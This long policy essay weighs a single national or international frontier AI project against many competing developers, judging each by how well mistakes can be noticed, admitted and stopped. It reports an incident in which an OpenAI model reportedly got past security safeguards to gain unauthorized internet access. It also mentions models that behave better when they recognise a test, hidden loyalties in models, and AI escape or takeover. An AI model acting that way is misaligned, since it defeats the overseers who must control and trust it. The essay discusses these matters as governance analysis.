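# Correctability and the Choice Between One Frontier AI Project and Many

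## The choice between one frontier AI project and many, and what both sides promise

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. In 2026, private companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build it, and they compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Politicians, researchers and the companies disagree about whether this should continue. Some want a single project, in which only one organization, national or international, may build frontier AI. Others want distributed development, in which several or many independent developers compete to build it. The dispute matters more as developers come closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, and to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field.

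Both sides say their arrangement best preserves humanity's ability to correct its mistakes. Supporters of a single project argue that a developer with no rivals can more easily stop when something looks wrong, and that one well-guarded laboratory would be harder to steal from than several. Supporters of distributed development argue that rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's failures, and that whoever holds a monopoly on the strongest AI could use it to become impossible to remove. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the two cases for Western countries, finds it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, and leans tentatively against it.

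### From one builder to anyone with a computer

At one end of the range is a US government project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first, as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* while criticizing nuclear analogies. The analogy is weak in one respect. The US government started the atomic bomb project and ran it throughout, as the Indian business newspaper Mint points out, but companies got to frontier AI first. A government project would therefore have to absorb them, outbid them or forbid them to continue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected Washington to fold the laboratories and the big cloud providers into a voluntary consortium once AI came close to general intelligence or superintelligence, according to Faster,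 Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that building AGI might go better as a government project but that this is unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

Several governments could instead run a project together under a treaty, much as European states pool money and scientists at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. No government could then direct the work alone, but rival states would have to agree on who may join, who votes and who sees the results. Such a project differs from an international inspectorate such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what others do with nuclear material and doesn't build reactors or bombs.

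A narrower monopoly would cover only the largest training runs. Training a model begins with pre-training, a long and very expensive computation that produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular uses at lower cost. Forethought sketches a project that would be allowed to do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share access to models near the state of the art with private companies, which would fine-tune them and compete to sell the results. Western developers would no longer race each other to train bigger models, and the project would have no products from which to earn monopoly profits. But Forethought questions what would make such a project respect its limits once it had very great power.

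The next option in the range is a few regulated companies. They keep competing, but under a common limit. A common limit is a rule, binding on all of them, about what they may train or how fast, with some means of checking and enforcing it. Forethought's version requires each company to get a central body's approval before it trains a significantly more capable model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* belongs in this part of the range because it calls for shared limits while defending competition as a protection against concentrated power. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published the essay on November 30, 2026.

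Adam Thierer prefers a larger and less regulated field of companies in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership, always in the name of safety, jobs or fairness.

Open weights are at the far end of the range from one project to many, because anyone may download them and nobody can recall them once a developer publishes them. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan E. Sanders, a data scientist, think the best Chinese open models are perhaps only a few months behind those of the leading American laboratories, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of their article in The Guardian. They add that large open models run on private servers and small ones on a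 laptop or a phone.

### Four questions inside the word "centralized"

People who call an arrangement centralized may mean that one organization builds the AI, that one authority can stop the work, that one body owns it, or that few people can use it. The six options differ on these points.

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who can stop the work | Who owns it | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
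| US government project | One organization | The president and appointed officials; Congress, through law and money | The government, perhaps with contractors | Whomever the government admits |
| Project of several governments | One organization | Member governments, by the treaty's voting rule | The members jointly | Whomever the treaty admits |
| Monopoly on the largest training runs | One trains, many adapt | The project's overseers, for training; each firm, for its own products | Public or private | Customers of competing firms |
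| A few regulated companies | A few | Each company for itself; the regulator for all | Shareholders | Customers, within the rules |
| Many companies | Many | Each company for itself | Shareholders | Customers |
| Open weights | Anyone able to train or adapt a model | Nobody, after publication | In practice, nobody | Anyone with the hardware |

Ownership is the easiest of the four to separate from the rest. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which calls this the worst idea of his career, reports that the government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions it thinks bad for citizens. The plan would change who profits and who can block decisions, but the same companies would go on building AI in competition with each other. A smaller stake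 may change less. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent, and Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes non-voting shares that would bring in money but no control. Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but he counts equity stakes, subsidies, purchasing contracts and national-security vetoes as nationalization already under way.

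The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in Zeteo on October 30, Ackerman (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not hold. Some readers mistook this for a bailout, and Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He suggested that the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A government that owned every laboratory could still either merge them into one or let them compete. As Forethought notes, a government can also involve itself deeply through defense contracts and partnerships without reducing the number of projects to one.

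The value of giving many organizations the power to stop frontier AI work depends on what each can stop. Suppose ten organizations each have an 80 percent chance of calling a halt when one is needed, and they judge independently. If they are competing developers and each can stop only itself, the work stops only if all ten act, which has a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If they are overseers of one project and any of them can halt it, the chance that at least one does is almost 100 percent. These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is generous, since ten overseers appointed by the same president may all fail together. A project that any of ten bodies can halt will also sometimes be halted when it should continue. Still, the example shows why someone who wants many organizations to be able to stop the work need not want many developers.

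### Where things stand in December 2026

Private companies still compete, and several of their leaders now ask for limits. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI's essay appeared the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. None of these proposals would create a single project. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that giant companies can afford and startups cannot. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report dated December 2, says that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject had brought no new laws and no real enforcement.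 The White House Accord, which the companies signed on September 29, is voluntary.

President Trump has also formed a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name is no evidence that Washington has started a superintelligence project. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and an executive order of September 29 required the whole executive branch to do the same, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. The Justice Department has a similarly named task force whose job is to coordinate prosecutions, set enforcement priorities and advise on legislation, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

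Some politicians reject every option in the table. In September, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence, pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

### What correcting a mistake takes

Correctability, the thing both camps promise, is the chance that people will notice a mistake, admit it, and stop or undo it before its effects become permanent. It has four parts:

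1. **Noticing.** Someone sees that something has gone wrong.
2. **Admitting.** Those with the power to act accept that it is a mistake.
3. **Stopping.** They can halt or undo it in time.
4. **Surviving.** The ability to do all this remains in place for the next mistake.

Each of the first three depends on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. If people notice 99 percent of mistakes, admit 90 percent of those they notice and can stop 30 percent of those they admit, they will correct about 27 percent of all mistakes, and better detection can hardly raise that figure. So an argument that people would notice more mistakes under one arrangement, or stop them more easily, settles little alone. Surviving instead determines how many chances people get, and failure there means lock-in, a state of affairs, good or bad, that those living under it can no longer change.

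The idea has two main sources. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper made correction the test of a political order. He replaced the question thinkers had asked since Plato, who should rule, with the question of how a society can arrange its institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He distinguished democracy from tyranny by whether people can get rid of their government without bloodshed. For policy he recommended piecemeal reform, in which the reformer changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what he expected, and adjusts. A utopian planner, who starts from a blueprint for the whole of society, changes so much at once that nobody can tell which measure caused which effect, and needs a strong central authority to push the plan through. Popper thought that even a well-meaning dictator would struggle to learn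 whether his measures worked, because people are afraid to complain to him. Supporters of distributed AI development can fairly use this argument, but Popper's test is whether people can remove those in charge. Voters can remove a president at an election, but they have no such power over the head of a private company. Gibbons makes a related point about Altman and Amodei, whom she describes as single individuals taking decisions that could eventually harm millions of people.

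In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the rest of the economy has adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. As an example, he cited a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised decision-makers to assume that they might be wrong and to prefer choices whose errors they could find quickly and reverse cheaply. This advice counts fairly clearly against publishing model weights, because nobody can reverse publication. It is less clear how the advice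 applies to the number of frontier AI projects. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he argued that large units, long lead times and heavy capital costs make a technology inflexible, which would count against both a single giant national project and the companies' present data centers. His cases also unfolded over decades, whereas AI companies can replace a model within months.

### Mistakes in the technology and mistakes by those in charge

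Popper worried about rulers and Collingridge about technologies, and people in the AI dispute divide in much the same way. Some worry about mistakes in the technology, where a system does something its builders did not intend or the builders misjudge what it can do. Others worry about mistakes by those in charge, where the system may work exactly as they wish and the harm comes from their aims or from how they run things. "Mistake" here also covers a deliberate seizure of power, though those who carry it out will regard it as a success.

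The two worries often appear together. In late November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control to AI that improves itself. Common Dreams reported the warning and also quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming: "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists." People who share Wang's worry generally have more reason to want one careful builder, while those who worry about people in power have more reason to want many. Forethought's researchers are unusually open about this connection. They lean against centralizing because of the concentration of power, and they say they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers do not share, below 10 percent, lower than many others do. They acknowledge that their conclusion could be wrong if the risk of AI takeover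 outweighs the danger of concentrated power. Ackerman is an exception to the pattern, because he mainly fears the people who run the companies but wants the state to take the companies over.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how a company can correct a technical mistake. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. OpenAI noticed the problem and acknowledged it, first internally and then publicly, even though it was judging its own mistake. It still had time to act, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Had the model copied its weights to a computer elsewhere, the pause would not have brought them back. It is doubtful whether the ability to correct such mistakes will last. Altman and Brockman write that the pause put OpenAI at a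 real competitive disadvantage, which makes the next one harder to choose. They also write that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which makes the next mistake harder to notice.

Mistakes by those in charge follow a less orderly course, as another example from OpenAI shows. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman because he had been, in the phrase Ackerman quotes, "not consistently candid in his communications." The directors believed they had noticed a mistake in the person running the company, and they had the legal power to act on it. Almost nobody else with influence agreed. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. On the directors' view, people outside the boardroom would not admit the mistake, so the attempt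 to stop it failed, and those who had tried to correct it lost the power to do so. But a law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Anyone who accepts that finding can see the dismissal as the mistake, which the staff and investors corrected in less than a week.

The two incidents differ most in how hard it was to admit a mistake. Nobody at OpenAI had a reason to argue that the model should have had its internet access. When the possible mistake is having a particular person in charge, that person helps decide whether it was a mistake, usually with allies and often with a sincere defense. A president who turned a national AI project against his opponents would be in the same position, and he would have appointed many of the officials whose job was to object.

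## The case for a single national or international project

People who want a single project usually start with the third step, stopping. They argue that a developer can notice a dangerous flaw in its newest model, admit it, and still press on, because every week of delay helps a rival catch up. The rival may have the same flaw without knowing it, so a developer that stops alone may lose its lead and see the dangerous model appear anyway. OpenAI did pause in September 2026, but its leaders wrote that this put the company at a disadvantage. Formal models of AI races differ on how strong this pressure is, depending on their assumptions. A developer with no rivals wouldn't face it and would lose only time by pausing.

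Supporters of a single project care most about the period when AI might begin to do most of the research that improves AI. Its capabilities could then rise very quickly, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a laboratory might go within months from models its staff can test properly to models they cannot. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that even a short-term monopoly would give the developer breathing space during this period, and that being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A monopolist could also ban some dangerous uses of AI and speed up safer ones that earn less money, whereas a company that refuses to sell a dangerous but profitable service may lose the customer to a competitor.

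A single project would also have fewer copies of its model weights to guard. Thieves who copy the weights become rivals, and nobody can recall the weights, so a theft can destroy the ability to stop development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation report which found that companies may be unable to keep weights from determined states without government help. But a single project would hold the most valuable weights in the world and might attract heavier attacks. MacAskill also thinks that an international project might find security harder than a purely American one, because more countries would take part.

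### Every extra project as another chance of disaster

Supporters also argue that each additional project adds another chance of catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Some supporters of a single project apply this analogy to AI, arguing that each project trying to build superintelligence draws from a mix of safe and unsafe systems, and that one unsafe system may be enough for a catastrophe. If *n* projects each have an independent chance *p* of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk would be 5 percent with one project, about 23 percent with five and about 40 percent with ten.

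The assumption of independence is doubtful. Developers use similar methods, hire each other's staff and copy each other's ideas, so they may well succeed or fail together. If their outcomes were perfectly correlated, ten projects would be no riskier than one. A single project would also take the risk more than once, because it would train a series of models. Supporters of a single project think competition raises *p* because hurried developers neglect safety, in which case the true figures would be worse than these. Opponents answer that a monopoly adds the risk that whoever runs it will abuse their power. In this example, that added risk would have to be large to make a single project as dangerous as five, because the project's total risk of irreversible disaster, from the technology and the people in charge together, would have to reach 23 percent.

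The argument also depends on whether safe systems could contain an unsafe one. If defenders with equally good AI can repair software faster than an attacker can break into it, one bad system among ten may do limited harm. If the attacker can release an engineered virus that spreads faster than anyone can make vaccines, nine good systems may not help much. Nobody knows which case superintelligence would more closely resemble. People who expect attackers to have the advantage have much more reason to want few projects.

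### Bostrom and Ord on coordination

Some of the argument for a single project predates OpenAI and Anthropic. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both be singletons. Bostrom argued that either could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may never solve, such as dangerous arms races. His *Superintelligence* (2014) applied similar reasoning to AI projects and argued that collaboration would reduce haste and allow more work on safety.

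Bostrom also gave the main objections. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, some of its people may leave, other states may intervene, and the success of its neighbors may inspire reform. None of this could happen to a bad singleton, because there would be nobody outside it, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce the danger, but that would help only as long as those in charge wanted the variety.

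In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first reach a state in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, and only then reflect at length on what future it wants, leaving the most irreversible choices until last. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the book, Ord said that handling dangerous technology wouldn't be that hard in a "single player game", but that when one country holds off, others might run ahead. He didn't recommend trying to slow technology down, which he thought would be extremely difficult in practice, and preferred better institutions for joint decisions between countries. Supporters of a single project can use Ord's account of the problem, but he didn't endorse their solution.

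Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a further reason to design such an institution early. It argues that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would choose the instructions that the AGI follows, and a large enough intelligence explosion could put the project so far ahead that nobody could overrule it. If a private company won, its chief executive might become a dictator in practice. Competition could therefore end in a monopoly under a winner nobody had chosen. This is the strongest reply to people who reject a single project because they fear concentrated power, but it works only if the explosion is fast, long and confined mostly to one project. The paper says this cannot be ruled out, but also says that it is not arguing for an international project all things considered.

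### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the purest version of a single project, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation, and cloud providers, who already track the size of training runs, would enforce the ban. AI for specific tasks such as reading medical images could continue as before.

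MAGIC's staff would begin with models about as capable as the largest of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and look for equally capable designs that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable models; otherwise they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Because MAGIC would need a proof of safety to continue, nobody would have to persuade its leaders that a particular model was a mistake. That would make the second step, admitting a mistake, easier than it is for competing developers, who continue unless they have a reason to stop.

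*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals, also includes MAGIC. It argues that a worldwide cap on computation would let MAGIC's researchers study how to control powerful AI without getting locked into a race. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls on countries first to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then to create international institutions that keep the ban from collapsing, and only after that to develop transformative AI under human control. The plan includes a single international laboratory, called GUARD, which would come after the ban. In both proposals, the single laboratory depends on a ban on everyone else's large training runs, which removes the race.

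Hausenloy and colleagues did not try to show that governments would accept such a ban. They were also optimistic about security, citing the US military's success in hiding the nature of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The public did not find out until the bombs fell, but the Soviet Union learned about the project earlier from Klaus Fuchs and other spies. They passed on so much that the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely followed the American design.

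### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill proposes an international project to build AGI, giving up global membership for a design he thinks the United States might accept. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He modeled the project on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first worldwide satellite communications network. Governments would jointly own the project and contract out the work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The treaty would have nine founding members. Five already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip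 factories, to make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

| Feature | What it would involve | Steps it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Nine founding members | Several governments share control, and most have their own voters and chip suppliers to answer to | Admitting, surviving |
| Weighted votes | Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders | Admitting, surviving |
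| Training threshold | Members train models above 10^27 operations only with the project's approval and under its oversight | Noticing, stopping |
| Very large training runs | The project pays for runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to build a lead | Stopping |
| Off switches | Leaders of all founding members can shut down data centers, half of them outside the United States | Stopping |
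| Split weights | Founders each hold part of the encrypted weights | Stopping, surviving |
| Benefits for outsiders | Countries that obey the training limit get a share of equity, cheap access and promises to respect their sovereignty | Stopping |
| Interim treaty | Members must make a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner | Surviving |

The training threshold in MacAskill's proposal does most to remove rivals to the project. A member country could use more than 10^27 calculations to train a model only if the project approved the run and could verify that the model would not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. That ability could start an intelligence explosion outside the project. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues had suggested a limit of 10^24, a thousand times lower. Any fixed limit is likely to go out of date, because developers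 keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted to lower their limit over time, and MacAskill would let the project adjust its own.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and the other founders 15 percent together. The treaty reserves 10 percent for all countries in good standing, and other members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, though companies that bought shares would not get votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. A list of major decisions would need larger majorities, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to place on the instructions it follows. One such limit should prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country or person. The higher threshold makes sense because most decisions on the list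 would be hard to reverse. Halting a training run is not on the list, but members would agree by a two-thirds vote on a scaling policy that sets rules for when development may continue. MacAskill hopes that members will keep watch on each other because each fears domination by the others. A Japanese or British prime minister also has less reason than a US president's own appointees to excuse what the president does with the project.

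The off switches and split weights guard against the United States taking over the data centers once AGI exists. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the proposal, suggests in a footnote protecting the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method from cryptography. Two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and six a curve of the fifth degree. The project could make the key to the weights the point where such a curve crosses the vertical axis, and give each of the nine founders one other point on the curve. Any six founders, two-thirds of them, could then work out the key. Five would learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through it and their five points. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder alternative to the off switches, in which each founder would hold its own share of the chips and could destroy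 that share if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

The interim treaty is the feature that most directly protects against lock-in. Forethought's researchers think nobody can design a good permanent system for governing AGI now, and that people will do better later with AI's help. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that its members began negotiating permanent agreements in 1969 and that the agreements took effect in 1973. But no member of Intelsat could have used satellites to make itself impossible to remove. The researchers also recommend fixed voting shares, because a country that could create digital citizens by the million could otherwise outvote everyone else.

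The table includes little about how a project would notice problems. The draft treaty requires extensive testing before a model counts as safe, but it doesn't specify much about who does the testing or what happens when an engineer disagrees with the director. Hastings-Woodhouse covers both in her plan for a project run by the US government, though she takes no position on whether such a project should exist. Engineers would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computation used in training grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. For emergencies she recommends something like CRITIC, the system that American intelligence agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could object anonymously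 through a representative, and the project would have to resolve the objection. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger a pause, and a board of experts, with authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train the next model.

### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the most desirable of the feasible proposals. He expects many of his specifics to be wrong and has no current plans to continue the work. He hesitates mainly because such a regime would be very unusual, might make decisions badly and slowly, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

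In a footnote to the newsletter edition, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant since he first drafted the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would be fairly muted, and more likely that companies will solve misalignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Gradual progress would leave no short period in which a pause of a few months is so valuable, and competing companies would have their own reason to make AI safe if customers refused to buy AI that misbehaves. Both changes weaken the argument about mistakes in the technology, which is where most supporters of a single project begin.

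His plan for very large training runs is also a gamble. He accepts that it would bring AGI sooner, and says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over its development. He reasons that far more safety work will get done once AI systems can do research themselves, so a pause after that point is more useful than the same amount of time before it. He thinks even imperfectly aligned AI researchers could contribute if they were only about as capable as people. But if the members reach that point and then decide not to slow down, they would have sped up AI and gained nothing in safety.

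It is also uncertain whether the United States would join. MacAskill argues that it would share the costs and gain foreign talent, secure chip supplies and a monopoly it would largely control. The other countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build a rival project. He thinks such a bargain is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. China could stay out, and a coalition racing against it would lack the freedom to stop that justified the monopoly. He regards a global project under the United Nations as more legitimate but less feasible, because it could stall in the Security Council and would give more to authoritarian governments.

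### A national project built to win

The best-known American proposal, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), has a different purpose. All 12 commissioners backed a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so their target was close to superintelligence. They asked Congress to give the government broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that puts defense orders ahead of others. Neither measure deals with testing, pausing or oversight. Neither would stop other companies from competing, so the program might not be a single project.

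Supporters of a national project can answer that a lead makes caution possible. A country can pause for six months if it is two years ahead, but not if it is level with its rival. This argument is fair as far as it goes, and MacAskill's larger training runs depend on the same idea. But a program that exists to win gives its managers a reason to extend a lead, and officials who pause will have to answer the charge that they are wasting it. An international project with the same lead would at least have members whose main interest was not an American victory.

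Hastings-Woodhouse shows how a national project could keep correction among its aims. She agrees that stopping autocratic states from dominating the world with AI should be a key priority for the United States, but she wants the project's leaders to be able to abandon the race if they find convincing evidence that they cannot build AGI safely. She also wants them to plan from the start for diplomacy with adversaries, and her plan includes a separate team to develop ways of verifying an international agreement. A government that adopted the Commission's goal without such measures would have the resources of a monopoly but would still have a competitor's reasons not to stop.

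### Bureaucracy and slow learning

The bureaucratic objection is that governments are slow, and committees of governments are slower. MacAskill lists two possible bad results, falling behind competitors and incompetence that could let AI escape human control. Forethought's researchers reply that other countries need meaningful influence over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. That would make the project faster, but the other members could no longer check the United States on decisions moved out of the committee. Bostrom thought a single authority's inefficiency could outweigh the gains from coordination, depending on its structure and on how serious the coordination problems were.

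Slowness is also less of a problem for a single project than it first appears, since one aim of a monopoly is to be able to go slowly. If a project without serious rivals takes an extra year to approve a model, it delays some benefits, perhaps very large ones for people with diseases that AI might help cure. Reacting slowly to an emergency would be worse, but the off switches would help there, because a leader can shut down a data center without first winning a vote.

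The objection that a single project would learn slowly is harder to answer. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of approaches and research groups would probably speed up AI safety research. They also quote a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. A sealed laboratory would lose that source of information and would be least likely to notice the mistakes its own staff had not thought to test for. Critics of centralization sometimes argue that fusion research slowed after governments concentrated their money on one kind of reactor, the tokamak. Others think fusion was too hard for the magnets and materials of the time.

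Supporters usually respond by proposing a variety of approaches within the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach to safety its own team. Hausenloy and colleagues go further, suggesting that MAGIC could consist of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though they warn that security and control would suffer. In that version, several groups would build and study the systems, while one authority could still stop all of them.

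## The case for many competing developers

People who want competing developers think a single authority over all frontier AI development is the greatest danger at issue. Whoever runs the only project also decides, in practice, what counts as a mistake, so the project is least likely to admit errors in that person's judgment.

Suppose the director of a national project has its models give better advice to the president's campaign than to the opposition's. An engineer objects, and the director truthfully replies that the models are working as intended. The engineer can resign and talk to reporters, but no other organization has a comparable model to check the story against, and voters who distrust the project can't switch to another one. If three companies had models of similar ability, engineers at two of them could ask the third company's model the same questions and publish the results.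 Customers could switch companies, and the opposition could use a competitor's model, so the president would gain less from controlling one company. Rivals do not always find each other's faults, but supporters of competition would rather rely on them than trust a single director to act fairly.

The physicist David Deutsch gives this view a philosophical basis. According to a Times Higher Education review of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he attributes the rise of the West to open societies where criticism flourished, rather than to geography or climate. He contrasts Athens with Sparta, a closed society that suppressed change. The quotation site Quotewise records his suggestion that the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes might be the only moral imperative, from which all other moral truths follow. Hall's *Objective Morality II* presents this duty as a new basis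 for morality. The duty alone doesn't determine how many AI companies there should be, because a monopoly might destroy the means of correction by silencing critics, but a superintelligence that escaped from one of ten competing companies might also destroy them.

### Racing, security and power

In their Forethought paper on Western AGI development, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson grant that a single Western project would have no Western rivals to race, but they think the gain may be small. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and a government could slow several companies through regulation without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reason to examine each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them. Customer demand helps only if customers can tell which products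 are safer. They can notice that a chatbot is rude, but almost nobody outside the company can see that it behaves better when it recognizes a test.

A merger's effect on racing between the United States and China is harder to predict. Merging all Western computing power would speed up the American side, and a longer lead may mean less racing, but China could merge its own developers in response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States leads by 12 months and that each side gains six months by merging. The lead stays at 12 months, or falls to nine if extra bureaucracy slows the American project by three. Hadshar and Davidson add that a government that had merged its developers to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

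They agree that thieves would probably find it harder to steal weights from one project. But attacks might begin earlier, before its defenses were ready, and a very large project might have more weak points than several small ones because it would have more staff and buildings. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though they say they are not experts in this. They guess that centralizing would protect weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to succeed and would have a stronger motive to try.

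The main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would combine the resources of several companies. It would have no commercial need to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI to pursue their own aims with. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can attend closely to one project but hardly to five. And a coup would be easier, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition in a model to serve one person or group.

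This is why Hadshar and Davidson think centralizing would probably be bad overall, though they call the question very unclear. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can achieve good enough security, if regulation fails to slow competing companies, or if China speeds up less than the United States. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the choice between the two. Good versions of both depend on a competent government, either to run one project or to regulate several, so it is unfair to compare competing companies under wise regulators with a single project under foolish managers, or the reverse.

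### Checks that a project could drop

A single project could promise to license its models to private firms, publish its risk analyses and stay out of politics, but Hadshar and Davidson argue that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. A company that stops selling access to a good model immediately loses customers and revenue to its competitors, whereas a monopoly's customers have nowhere else to go. If a law required the project to license its models, officials could suspend it for 90 days after a cyberattack and then keep renewing the suspension. Each renewal would be easy to defend, and nobody running the project would suffer from it.

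Competition also depends on policy, so it differs less from the checks inside a government project than it seems to. Antitrust law discourages mergers, and a president might use emergency powers to direct several companies at once. Still, a president who wanted to end competition would have to overcome several rich companies and their shareholders, in court and in public, whereas he might end a check inside a government project by replacing its director. Competition also serves only the wishes that customers will pay for. If a company decided that its best model was worth more in its own laboratory than on sale, competition wouldn't give the public access to it.

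### Whether competition would last

Hadshar and Davidson don't think it is inevitable that the West will end up with one project. Some people argue that it will, so it's better to design a good one early, and Hadshar and Davidson accept that early design would be better if centralization were coming. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. Suppose training AGI costs each company $100 billion and customers will pay $250 billion in total for the results. Two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit, though three could not.

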